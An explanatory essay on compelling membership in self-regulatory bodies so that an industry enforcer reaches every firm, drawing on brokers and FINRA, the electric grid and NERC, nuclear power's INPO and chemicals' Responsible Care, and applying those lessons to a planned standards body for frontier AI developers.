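# Compelling membership so that an industry enforcer reaches every firm

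## Why firms outside an industry enforcer are a problem

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for the industry's firms. One SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), oversees American stockbrokers, and another, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), oversees the companies that run the electric grid. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an SRO for the most capable AI models, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

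The usual case for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that insiders understand a technical business better than officials do and can change its rules faster. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that Congress has accepted that case for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing. The usual complaint is that an industry will go easy on itself. Neither point matters until it is settled which firms the rules bind, and a private body starts with only the firms that consent. The 1975 amendments to the securities laws (archived by FRASER) define a member of a securities association as "any broker or dealer who agrees to be regulated by such association". A firm that has not agreed is beyond the association's reach unless another law changes that.

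### What the supervising agency does

An SRO can work alone, but FINRA and NERC each have a supervising agency, the government body that approves an SRO's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. For FINRA, this is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the SEC's broad powers.

An SRO under the SEC must file every proposed rule change. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments, and has 45 days (90 if it extends the period) to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. If the SEC does not act by the deadline, the change counts as approved. Fee changes, interpretations of existing rules and housekeeping changes take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite the SRO's rules on its own initiative.

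A firm that the SRO has punished or refused to admit can also ask the SEC for a review within thirty days. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive, and it can order the SRO to admit an applicant. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the SEC suspends it. If an SRO fails to enforce its own rules without a good reason, it can lose its registration and its officers can lose their posts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has a comparable role over NERC. FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region* states that the commission certifies NERC and may approve its standards or direct changes to them.

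All these powers concern an SRO's dealings with firms that belong to it or want to. An order to admit an applicant helps a firm that wants to join, but does nothing about one that prefers to stay outside. Even with excellent supervision, an industry enforcer may therefore still not reach every firm.

### What staying outside is worth

In a hypothetical market, five AI developers each sell $1 billion a month. They set up an SRO that requires members to hold back each new model for a month of safety testing. If all five belong, they all face the same delay, and none loses sales to a rival because of it.

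Now suppose one of them is a holdout, a firm that could join the body but chooses to stay outside it. The holdout releases its model on time, and for that month it takes a tenth of each member's sales. Each of the four members loses $100 million, and the holdout gains $400 million. With two holdouts, the three members lose $100 million each, and the holdouts gain $150 million each. The remaining cases can be calculated the same way.

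| Firms outside | Each outside firm gains | Each member loses | Staying out beats joining by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| 2 | $150 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| 3 | $67 million | $100 million | $167 million |
| 4 | $25 million | $100 million | $125 million |
| 5 | nothing | (no members) | $100 million |

The last column compares a firm's position outside with what it would have if it joined and no other firm changed its position. With two firms outside, for instance, each gains $150 million. If one joined, it would give up that gain and lose $100 million to the remaining holdout, a difference of $250 million. If only one firm is outside, its joining would complete the membership, so it would lose only the $400 million it gains by staying out.

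A firm therefore does better by staying out, whatever the other firms do, and it gains the most when it is the last holdout. This makes it harder for an SRO to recruit the remaining firms as more join.

In the bottom row, where nobody joins, every firm sells $1 billion, just as it would if everybody joined. The firms therefore lose no money when the scheme collapses. Only the testing is lost, and most of the people who would have benefited from it are not the firms' shareholders.

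These amounts assume that each member loses a tenth of its sales however many rivals are outside. If each member instead loses a tenth to every outside firm, an outside firm gains $400 million when it is alone, $300 million when two firms are outside, $200 million when there are three, and $100 million when there are four. The last holdout still gains the most, but the advantage of staying out over joining is now $400 million at every stage, because a member loses more when more firms are outside. Under this assumption, each recruit is therefore no longer harder to win than the one before.

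Other assumptions matter at least as much. The holdout's model has to be about as good as the members', and the holdout needs the computing capacity to serve 40 percent more business at short notice. Buyers also have to not care whether a model has been tested. If hospitals and banks refused untested models, sales would shift to the members and nobody would need to compel firms to join. The $400 million figure also depends on customers returning after a month, and it is much too low if they stay with the firm they moved to.

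Some evidence suggests that developers reason this way. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI cut its testing time before release under the same pressure. Anthropic's explanation is a company's account of its own decision and doesn't show how much a month's delay would have hurt it, but a member of an enforcer would reason the same way about a competitor outside it.

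### Why expulsion may be no penalty

Suppose that all five firms belong and one skips its month of testing. If the SRO expels it, expulsion rewards it for breaking the rule, because as the only firm outside it is free to release on time and collects $400 million with each new model.

Fines work no better, because a firm can resign instead of paying. A purely voluntary body can't collect a fine larger than the value of membership to the firm, and in the example that value is negative. The same limit applies to suspensions, compulsory audits and anything else the body might impose.

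WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* explains that federal law requires brokers to belong to a registered association in order to trade, and that FINRA is the only one they can join. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted that a brokerage faced irreparable harm "if expelled from FINRA and the entire securities industry", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024). Expulsion from FINRA means expulsion from the industry only because the firm has nowhere else to do business. A trade body cannot make the same threat if its members can manage without it.

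### Three ways to bind a firm

*Voluntary membership with inducements* leaves a firm free to refuse but offers it a reason to join, which might be a government contract, a say in the rules or some protection from lawsuits. A California bill, SB 813, would give liability benefits to AI companies that pass review by licensed private verifiers. In the example, a benefit worth more than $400 million per release would bring in the last holdout, so Thomas goes a little too far in objecting that a voluntary scheme of this kind cannot resolve the competition that leads developers to underinvest in safety. But nobody knows beforehand what a legal shield is worth to a particular firm, and it has to be worth most to the firm with the most to gain by staying outside. The members could just afford to pay the holdout to join, since the four of them lose $400 million together, but each of them would then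 rather be the firm receiving the money.

*Mandatory membership* is a legal rule that a firm may not do a given kind of business unless it belongs to the SRO. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* contains such a rule for brokers. Under this kind of rule, a firm that stays outside the SRO to save a month of testing gives up its own $1 billion a month and cannot lawfully take other firms' customers. Expulsion becomes the heaviest penalty available, severe enough that someone outside the SRO should be able to review it.

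*Statutory registration* is a legal rule that puts a firm on the enforcer's list and under its standards whether or not the firm is a member. For example, eCFR's *Jurisdiction and applicability* requires every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system in the contiguous United States to register and comply, while membership in NERC is "free, voluntary, and open", according to NERC's *Members*. A firm that resigns its membership leaves the meetings but must still comply. Expulsion is also ineffective as a penalty, so an enforcer built this way needs some other way to give its fines or orders the force of law.

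Registration also obliges a firm to obey the rules without giving it the right to vote on them, whereas membership tends to combine the two. This is useful when a legislature wants a firm to comply but does not want it on the board. Compelling either registration or membership requires a statute, however, and a designer without one can only offer inducements.

### The firms that are hard to reach

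Holdouts are hard to reach because staying out is profitable, but money is not every holdout's motive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A firm that believes its rivals wrote the rules has a reason to stay out even if the rules are good.

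New entrants are hard to reach because the enforcer may not know they exist until they already have a dangerous product. An established firm can also set up a new one to escape the enforcer.

Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Once the parameters are published, the enforcer has no service left to suspend.

A domestic enforcer has little power over a foreign developer with no staff or property in the country, even when people there use the developer's models every day.

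These groups overlap. A new company abroad that publishes its weights belongs to three of them, and a law that deals with ordinary holdouts may not reach it. Thomas argues that mandatory membership removes the race to cut safety because every lab would face the same standard, but this holds only for labs the law reaches. If the fifth firm in the example is in another country and keeps its access to American customers, a statute binding the other four leaves the $400 million unchanged. Thomas concedes in a later article that foreign software is a problem that "no scheme can fully resolve".

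### A test of coverage

A designer can check any proposed membership rule by listing every firm able to cause the harm and stating the legal or commercial fact that binds each one.

The list begins with the harm because a membership roll leaves out the very firms that matter here. Percentages drawn from the roll can also overstate coverage. In the example, four of the five firms are members, which is 80 percent, but the holdout makes $1.4 billion of the $5 billion in total sales during the month of delay, so the members' share of sales is only 72 percent. If the harm is help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power network, even that figure is irrelevant, since one untested model may be enough to cause it. Beginning with the harm also spares firms whose products could not cause it, since they can safely stay outside.

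The second half of the test requires a fact, such as a statute that makes unlicensed business illegal, or a cloud provider's refusal to rent computers to a non-member that cannot rent them elsewhere. An expectation that a firm will join does not count, and a contract counts only while the firm cannot withdraw from it.

Brokers may not trade without joining their industry's enforcer, so it reaches all of them. A looser arrangement does not guarantee this. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as part of a self-regulatory framework. The signatories include even xAI, which in April had been the only major lab outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body, and Meta,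 whose chief executive had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). But each signatory is bound only by its own promise and any embarrassment that would follow from breaking it, and a developer that did not sign has made no such promise.

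## Deciding whether voluntary membership is enough: nuclear power and chemicals

An industry body can enroll every firm even when membership is voluntary. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts, and the utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets safety standards and assesses how well each plant meets them. No statute required utilities to join, but every one that ran a reactor did. The chemical industry tried something similar ten years later, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, but about nine in ten American chemical firms did not join.

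Nuclear and chemical companies had much the same motive for regulating themselves, since a disaster at one company could turn the public against its whole industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how self-regulation changed nuclear power after the accident, but its title fits chemicals equally well. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A shared reputation gives firms a reason to set up a self-regulatory body, but it gives any single firm little reason to join, because a holdout's reputation recovers along with everyone else's, so something else must have brought the last utilities into INPO.

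### Why every nuclear utility joined

A company needs a federal license to run a power reactor, so INPO's founders had a complete list of possible members from the start. The list was also short; King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that nuclear power involved even fewer companies than the chemical program did. Because a reactor takes years to license and build, INPO would hear of any newcomer before it started operating.

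Government regulation also limited competition between utilities, so a company that skimped on training its operators could not use the savings to win a neighboring utility's customers. In the example of the five AI developers, the whole $400 million reward for staying out came from winning rivals' customers. A company that stays out but cannot win those customers saves only the cost of complying.

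INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that issues the licenses. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO assesses a plant in confidence. If the owner does not fix the problems INPO finds, INPO can show its assessment to the NRC, which can send its own inspectors and shut the plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had gone to the NRC twice, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Resigning from INPO would not have protected a utility in trouble, because the NRC had power over it either way and the utility would have lost INPO's private warning.

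Chief executives also put pressure on each other. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face others who would suffer from an accident there, which King and Lenox point out is embarrassing even in private. In a group this small, an absent company would also stand out. But embarrassment alone probably does little. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year and considered shaming its most effective tool, yet its results were poor.

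Insurance may have added to the pressure. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* describes Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) as the dominant insurer of American nuclear plants against property damage. NEIL is one of several mutuals that the nuclear industry set up itself, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. A mutual's policyholders own it and pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to turn away a careless operator. If NEIL sold policies only to INPO members, a utility that left INPO would have to find one of the few other insurers or run its reactor without property insurance.

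INPO's own claim is weaker. Its *Member services* tells companies that implementing the institute's standards helps them "meet or exceed regulatory and insurance requirements". A utility could meet such requirements without joining, so the claim shows that insurance encourages good practice, but not that it compels membership. If insurers are to compel membership in place of a statute, the policy itself should make membership a condition and state what happens to a firm's cover if it resigns or is expelled.

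After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, and its chairman emeritus, Zack Pate, explained to the commission how self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, 2010). Some commissioners nevertheless thought it might be necessary to require firms to join such a body before drilling in areas that regulators consider risky (Insurance Journal, *White House Panel*, 2010). Although every utility had joined INPO, they evidently did not expect every oil company to join a similar body voluntarily.

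### Who stayed out of Responsible Care

The chemical program, Responsible Care, began in October 1989 as a condition of membership in the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The codes set no limits on pollution, and at first nobody outside the firm had to check the assessment.

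A firm that disliked all this could leave the association or never join. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that it would still enjoy many of the benefits, because the association's lobbying helped non-members too. Associations in other countries often required less of their members. *Voluntary Codes* notes that a company could belong to many of these associations without taking part in Responsible Care.

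To measure who joined Responsible Care, King and Lenox matched employment records to the chemical plants that reported toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency. This gave them 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

But the members were large. They owned about a third of the plants, and the association's whole membership of around 180 companies made most of the industry's output by volume. An advocate could therefore cite output to say that the program covered most of the industry, while a critic could count companies and say that it covered a tenth. Since an accident like Bhopal can happen at a single plant, the most useful figure for judging that risk is the two-thirds of plants outside the program.

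To compare members with non-members, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted every plant's emissions from its size and line of business. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. They also asked business students which companies and brands they recognized. Their estimates and sample averages imply that a firm's chances of being a member in 1990 were roughly as follows. Each row after the first changes one characteristic by one standard deviation, a typical difference between firms.

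| Type of firm | Chance of belonging |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect | 3% |
| Better known | 5% |
| Dirtier than similar firms | 5% |
| Larger | 9% |
| In a dirtier line of chemicals | 9% |

Big firms and firms in dirty lines of business had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so it makes sense that they joined. The third row is more troubling, because firms that polluted more than their peers were about 50 percent more likely to belong than an average firm. Perhaps they joined so that if a plant had an accident or a neighbor sued, they could show that they had followed the industry's accepted practice.

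Dirty firms may instead have joined to learn from cleaner ones, and King and Lenox concede that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Dirty firms are also the ones an enforcer most needs to reach, so it helps coverage when they join, but it is a problem if membership does not change them.

Members apparently did not improve faster than outsiders. In one set of comparisons, they cut their relative emissions more slowly. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, King and Lenox found no significant effect of membership, but that method relied only on evidence from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

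Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the program's effect from the kind of firm that joins. They predicted a company's membership partly from the circumstances of its other plants. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the program without directly changing what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant still got no cleaner than similar plants owned by non-members, the program probably was not helping. The method fails if Dow carries cleaner technology from one plant to the other, though their statistical tests gave no sign of this.

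An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution relative to a plant's level of activity, measured by its number of employees. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program.

The early version also shows how firms came to be members. An otherwise average plant had a 40 percent chance of being in the program if its owner had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, compared with 7 percent if it had not. Many companies had therefore joined a lobbying group before it had a safety code. Between 1988 and 2001, the number of member firms in the sample grew only from 126 to 142.

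### Why a partial membership can last

Judging by the table for the five AI developers, a voluntary scheme should unravel, but Responsible Care lasted. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, offers a reason, based on work by Segerson and Dawson. Some firms will keep a program going if they expect its collapse to bring regulation that would cost them more than membership does.

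Suppose that Congress will impose rules costing each developer $300 million per release unless at least four of the five developers belong. With four inside, each member loses $100 million to the holdout. A member that left would take $150 million from the remaining three, but it would also trigger the rules. Its net loss would be $150 million, more than the $100 million it loses by staying, so it stays. The fifth developer gains $400 million by staying out and has no reason to join, so membership remains at four.

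To bring in the fifth developer, Congress could insist that all five join and raise the cost of its rules above $400 million. It would then be threatening four compliant companies because of one holdout, which might doubt that Congress would follow through. Threatening the holdout alone with a penalty of the same size would be more credible. The NRC could make this kind of threat because it could close one utility's plant and leave the others running.

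Lenox thinks that large chemical specialists such as Dow and DuPont sustained Responsible Care, while the firms outside it tended to be smaller or to make few chemicals. The public would hardly notice whether a small firm belonged, so its absence did not endanger the program. Voluntary membership is tolerable if small firms can do only a little harm, but it is poorly suited to a hazard that does not grow with company size.

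### What expulsion and outside checks can fix

In 2000 the chemical association still said it had never expelled a member. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, was much stricter. Nash reports that it suspended several firms for missing a deadline in 1992, terminated three memberships in 1995 when firms refused an outside check of their policies, and terminated nine more after it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits.

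It could do this because its members needed the audits. Responsible Care required manufacturers to look into their distributors' safety practices, and a handful of the 16 manufacturers in one study had stopped using distributors that fell short. A distributor that lost its membership therefore risked losing suppliers too. This threat was limited because many distributors also bought from manufacturers outside Responsible Care.

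Expulsion may also affect who applies. Lenox describes how he and Nash compared four trade associations' programs, using more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that did not attract dirtier firms had a history of expelling members, and the others did not. Four programs are too few to settle the matter, and Lenox presents the link as speculation. But a firm that wants membership to hide its poor record would plausibly avoid an association that might expel it.

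The chemical association did tighten its rules. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to the critical findings by saying that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security program now included outside verification. Outside certification of members followed in 2005. The American Chemistry Council reports more than 2,000 outside audits at members' facilities since 2004.

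Later assessments are somewhat more favorable. In preliminary results, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that certification lowered emissions from members' plants compared with other chemical plants. But members' plants still emitted more than the others. Certification also did not significantly change how fast their emissions were falling compared with those of non-members, which seems at odds with the main result. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. King thinks effective programs tend to have impartial checks on members and some outside power to discipline them.

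None of this reaches firms that do not belong, and expelling a laggard adds one more firm to that group. Lenox accepts that firms that never join are harder to deal with. Antitrust law restricts how members can punish them, and one remedy is to ask the government to impose the standard on the whole industry. Outside checks could reduce membership by making it more expensive, but they could also attract clean firms by making membership worth more to customers.

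### When to rely on voluntary membership

Voluntary membership is enough only if every firm able to cause the harm would lose more than it gained by staying out, even as the last holdout. Nuclear power met this condition because a holdout would gain few customers and could lose its plant. Someone other than the industry body, such as a regulator or an essential supplier, must also be the one to impose the loss. If new firms can enter the industry, the designer must ask the same question about each of them.

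A designer who is unsure whether the condition holds can look for signs that it does not, the clearest being a stable group of firms that stay outside. Responsible Care gained thirty firms between 1990 and 1996, or five a year. At that pace, it would have needed more than 250 years to reach the rest of King and Lenox's sample.

A record without expulsions is harder to interpret, because a body that can report laggards to a regulator may never need to expel one. Nash also mentions reports that some chemical companies resigned under pressure to improve, and a resignation does not count as an expulsion even if the association wanted the firm gone. A better test is whether any member has lost something it valued because it broke the rules. If none has, and the members polluted more than their peers when they joined and have improved no faster since, they are probably using membership to shield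 themselves from scrutiny.

Frontier AI looks more like chemicals than nuclear power. It has few leading developers, as nuclear power had few utilities, so a body such as the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might sign up all of them. But those developers compete for the same customers, so one that stayed out could take business from the others, which a utility could not do to its neighbors. A mutual insurer for AI developers might make staying out more expensive if they needed its cover. Even then, a new company can start training models without a license, so a complete membership may not stay complete from one year to the next.

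## Making membership a condition of doing business: American brokers

For American stockbrokers, as for chemical companies, joining their industry's enforcement body was once voluntary. In 1938 Congress let a brokers' association favor its own members. In 1964 Congress put the firms that had stayed outside under direct government supervision, and in 1983 it made membership a condition of doing business. Until 2024, however, an old exemption still let some very large trading firms remain outside.

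### Better prices for members

The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed securities dealers to form associations and register them with the SEC. Brokers came to join one of these, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. The act did not require any firm to join, but the association could adopt a rule that members must treat a non-member dealer as an ordinary customer, giving it the same prices, commissions and terms as the public and none of the discounts that dealers gave one another.

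Many dealers made their living from those discounts. Suppose an investment bank sells a new bond to the public for $1,000 and to member dealers for $980. A member that resells the bond for $1,000 keeps $20. A non-member has to pay $1,000 and makes nothing, because its customers can buy the bond elsewhere at that price.

The penalty also grew with membership. While few dealers belonged, a non-member could still buy at a discount from other non-members. Once most dealers belonged, it had hardly anyone left to buy from. Each firm that joined therefore made the next one easier to recruit. The last holdout among bond dealers would lose the most by staying out, whereas in the example of the five AI developers the last holdout gains the most.

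But a discount matters only to a firm that buys from members. A company that sold shares in its own mutual fund got them from the fund. A dealer that raised money for oil wells or apartment buildings got its securities from the people running the venture. Firms like these could do business without joining NASD, and their customers could be cheated as easily as a member's.

### Direct supervision by the SEC

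Under the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964, a registered broker that did not belong to an association could trade away from the stock exchanges only if the firm and its staff met the SEC's standards of training and experience. The SEC could test the staff itself or have them take an association's examination. It could also write rules of conduct for these firms, including safeguards against unreasonable commissions, and charge them for the extra work their non-membership caused.

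The program became known as SECO, short for "SEC only". It resembled statutory registration, except that the enforcer was a government agency. A dealer that distrusted a body run by its competitors could choose to be regulated by the government instead.

Because firms could choose SEC supervision over NASD membership, the government had to duplicate much of what NASD did. SEC staff had been directly supervising and inspecting 600 firms, according to the agency's annual report for 1983 (SEC 1984). The arrangement may also have limited how strict NASD could be, because a member that found it too demanding could resign and be supervised by the SEC instead.

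### The 1983 rule

The SEC and NASD worked together on the legislation that abolished SECO. The chairman's letter in the annual report announces the change without explaining it, but limited resources are a likely reason. The chairman complains of "personnel reductions and budgetary constraints" and calls for regulators to consolidate overlapping work. Money alone was probably not the problem, since the SEC could charge non-members for supervising them and its total fees came to 110 percent of its budget that year. Staff were scarcer, falling from 1,982 staff-years in 1981 to 1,921 in 1983, and handing 600 firms to NASD freed inspectors for other work.

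The bill seems to have met little resistance. The House passed it on May 17, 1983, and the Senate on May 25. Its other provisions covered matters such as filing fees and SEC officials' travel expenses. The 600 firms nevertheless had grounds to object, because they could no longer choose a government supervisor and would have to pay and obey an association to which their competitors already belonged. The SEC still oversaw NASD and could overturn its decisions, which partly addressed these objections.

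*Public Law 98-38* (1983) barred brokers and dealers required to register with the SEC from trading most securities unless they belonged to a registered association or traded only on an exchange of which they were members. Congress put this rule in section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act and gave firms six months to comply, until December 1983.

The provision applies to firms that are *required* to register, so a firm cannot avoid it by neglecting to register, but a firm with a valid exemption from registration is exempt from membership too. It covers attempts to persuade someone to buy or sell as well as completed trades, so a firm cannot solicit customers first and join later.

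The exception for exchange members exists because an exchange is itself an SRO. A firm that trades only on its own exchange already has an enforcer for everything it does. Once it trades anywhere else, that exchange oversees only part of its business, and the firm must join the association.

The law also made trading without membership a breach of a federal statute, so the SEC could act against holdouts. NASD now had only to decide whom to admit and how to discipline its members.

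In the next paragraph of the act, section 15(b)(9), Congress allowed the SEC to exempt any broker or class of brokers from the membership requirement, with or without conditions, whenever the SEC considered this consistent with the public interest and the protection of investors.

### An exemption older than the rule

The SEC already had an exemption it could use. In 1965, when SECO was new, the SEC had excused certain exchange members that did a little business elsewhere. Some floor traders, for instance, received a share of the commission when a customer they had introduced to another firm bought a security off the exchange. The SEC thought this income was usually nominal and saw little point in regulating the business separately.

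The exemption, later numbered Rule 15b9-1, had three conditions. The firm had to belong to a national securities exchange, it could not carry customer accounts, and its gross income from trading outside its own exchanges could not exceed $1,000 a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemption for certain exchange members* (2014) still contained these conditions almost fifty years later.

In 1976 the SEC stopped counting income from proprietary trading, which means buying and selling with a firm's own money for its own profit, toward the $1,000, provided that the firm traded with or through another registered broker. This too made sense on an exchange floor, because if a trader in New York wanted to buy a stock on an exchange in another city, a member of that exchange would carry out the order and answer to the exchange for it.

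Together, the two parts exempted a firm that earned $900 in outside commissions and $50 million from outside trading with its own money, because only the commissions counted as income. They did not exempt a firm that earned $1,100 in commissions and did no trading of its own.

The SEC wrote both parts for SECO, before any broker had to join an association. It kept them in 1983, so provisions that had reduced paperwork for some floor traders began to exempt firms from compulsory membership.

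Trading then moved from exchange floors to computers. By 2023 the United States had 24 registered exchanges and many private venues, and a new kind of company used algorithms to trade its own money across all of them at very high speed. Such a company had no customers, so however much it traded, it met every condition of the exemption if it belonged to at least one exchange and sent its outside trades through another broker.

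### A $222 billion firm outside FINRA

In April 2023, one exempt company, which the SEC did not name, traded $222 billion of listed stocks away from any exchange, counting purchases and sales together, according to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023). That was an average of more than $11 billion per trading day, and 3.1 percent of all off-exchange trading in listed stocks that month. None of the company's income from this trading counted toward the exemption's $1,000 limit.

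Suppose FINRA had detected a suspicious pattern in the company's off-exchange trades. It could see the orders, because brokers report them to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. But unless the company was a member, FINRA had no authority of its own to open an investigation, demand documents or enforce its rules against it.

FINRA could still have done some of the work under contract. Exchanges often pay it to carry out regulatory tasks. But it would have applied the rules of the exchange each company belonged to, as that exchange interpreted them, and the exchange would have kept the final decision. Two companies that made the same trade could therefore have faced different rules if they belonged to different exchanges. The contracts could also expire, and either side could end them.

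U.S. Treasury bonds trade entirely off the exchanges, so no exchange supervised that business and no contract covered it. The 1983 statute had left out "exempted" securities, a class that includes Treasuries, but by 2023 the law no longer did, and only Rule 15b9-1 excused these traders from joining FINRA. FINRA requires its members to report their Treasury trades, so a member reported its trades with non-members, but no one had to report a trade between two non-members. The SEC estimates that seven firms outside FINRA traded over $6 trillion of Treasuries in 2022 on the large electronic platforms whose trades FINRA can see.

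The SEC's figures for listed stocks cover two separate months:

| | September 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange members outside FINRA | 73 | 64 |
| Those that placed orders in listed stocks | 53 | 45 |
| Their off-exchange trading | $440 billion | $405 billion |
| Share of all off-exchange trading | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Off-exchange trading by the largest firm | $180 billion | $222 billion |
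| Their trading on exchanges they did not belong to | $311 billion | $262 billion |

In the second month, nine fewer firms were outside FINRA, but the firms outside did a larger share of off-exchange trading. A regulator that counted only firms would have concluded that the gap was closing. Most of the firms outside FINRA did very little off-exchange trading. In April 2023, a dozen of them did 90 percent of the group's total, and the largest did more than half.

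FINRA told the SEC that non-members were potential respondents in 5 percent of the market investigations it conducted in 2020 and 2021. That is about the same as their share of off-exchange stock trading. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of trading, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that non-members broke the rules more often than members did. The better case for closing the gap is that when a non-member did break the rules, FINRA had to rely on someone else to act.

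### The 2023 amendment

The SEC first proposed narrowing the exemption in March 2015, proposed the change again in July 2022, and adopted it in August 2023. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, described the exemption as "older than the cell phone era" in the agency's announcement (SEC, 2023).

Trading firms such as Virtu and PEAK6 objected, as did the exchange operator Cboe. They argued that the exchanges already supervised these firms, that the audit trail let the exchanges follow trades made elsewhere, and that FINRA membership would be costly and redundant. Nasdaq shared some of these doubts, but it supported compulsory membership for firms that traded off the exchanges or in bonds.

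The SEC replied that each exchange concentrates on its own market, while FINRA specializes in off-exchange trading. It also pointed out that the law lets it divide the work among the SROs a firm belongs to, for example by naming one to examine the firm's finances for all of them. Dividing the work addresses the worry about repeated inspections better than the worry about paying another set of fees.

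The objection that FINRA would duplicate the exchanges' supervision fails for Treasuries, because no exchange supervised that trading. It is stronger for firms that mainly trade options. The SEC found 35 firms outside FINRA that had traded options on exchanges they did not belong to, but this was only about 3 percent of those firms' options trading, and their own exchanges already oversaw the rest.

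The amendment replaced the $1,000 allowance and the exclusion for proprietary trading with two exemptions for exchange members without customer accounts. The first covers orders that a firm sends to its own exchange but that the exchange passes to another because federal rules protect a better price displayed there. The SEC does not make the firm join FINRA because of these orders, since the firm did not choose to trade elsewhere. The second covers orders that combine an option with the underlying stock, when the firm trades the stock elsewhere solely to complete the order.

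Firms had until September 6, 2024, to comply. The National Law Review's *SEC Narrows Exemption from FINRA Membership for Broker-Dealers* (2023) said the change would bring in "nearly all broker-dealers". Mondaq's *SEC Significantly Narrows Exemption From FINRA Membership for Proprietary Trading Firms* explains that a firm could avoid joining by trading only on exchanges of which it was a member. The 64 firms that the SEC counted in April 2023 are therefore an upper limit on how many had to join. Of the 64, 22 belonged to only one exchange, and some of those may have traded nowhere else. A firm that wanted to keep trading Treasuries had to join.

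In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 611, which requires trading venues to guard against executing an order in a listed stock at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), the proposal would also amend Rule 15b9-1, because that rule's exemption for orders that an exchange passes on refers to Rule 611 by number. The repeal proposal would not restore the old freedom for proprietary trading or change the separate plan that protects prices in options.

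The wording of the amendment could still matter to small exchange members. If the SEC repeals Rule 611, an exchange might keep passing stock orders to other exchanges because its members like getting better prices. Those orders would no longer serve to comply with Rule 611, so unless the SEC rewrites the exemption to cover them, a firm might have to join FINRA or tell its exchange to stop passing on its orders.

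### Futures: making members refuse outsiders

Futures traders have their own SRO, the National Futures Association (NFA). It keeps outsiders from doing business by forbidding its members to handle futures business for any firm that should belong to the NFA but does not.

The idea resembles the Maloney Act's, but the penalty is harsher. A securities dealer outside NASD could still buy from members at the public price, while a futures firm that should belong to the NFA but doesn't cannot get any member to deal with it. Futures orders ordinarily reach an exchange through a broker that belongs to the NFA, so the firm has almost no way into the market.

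The NFA's approach also makes evasion easier to detect. Under section 15(b)(8), the SEC has to find the firm that is trading unlawfully, and that firm may be trying to hide. The NFA can discipline the member that dealt with the outsider. It already knows who its members are, and each has a reason to check a new client's status before accepting an order.
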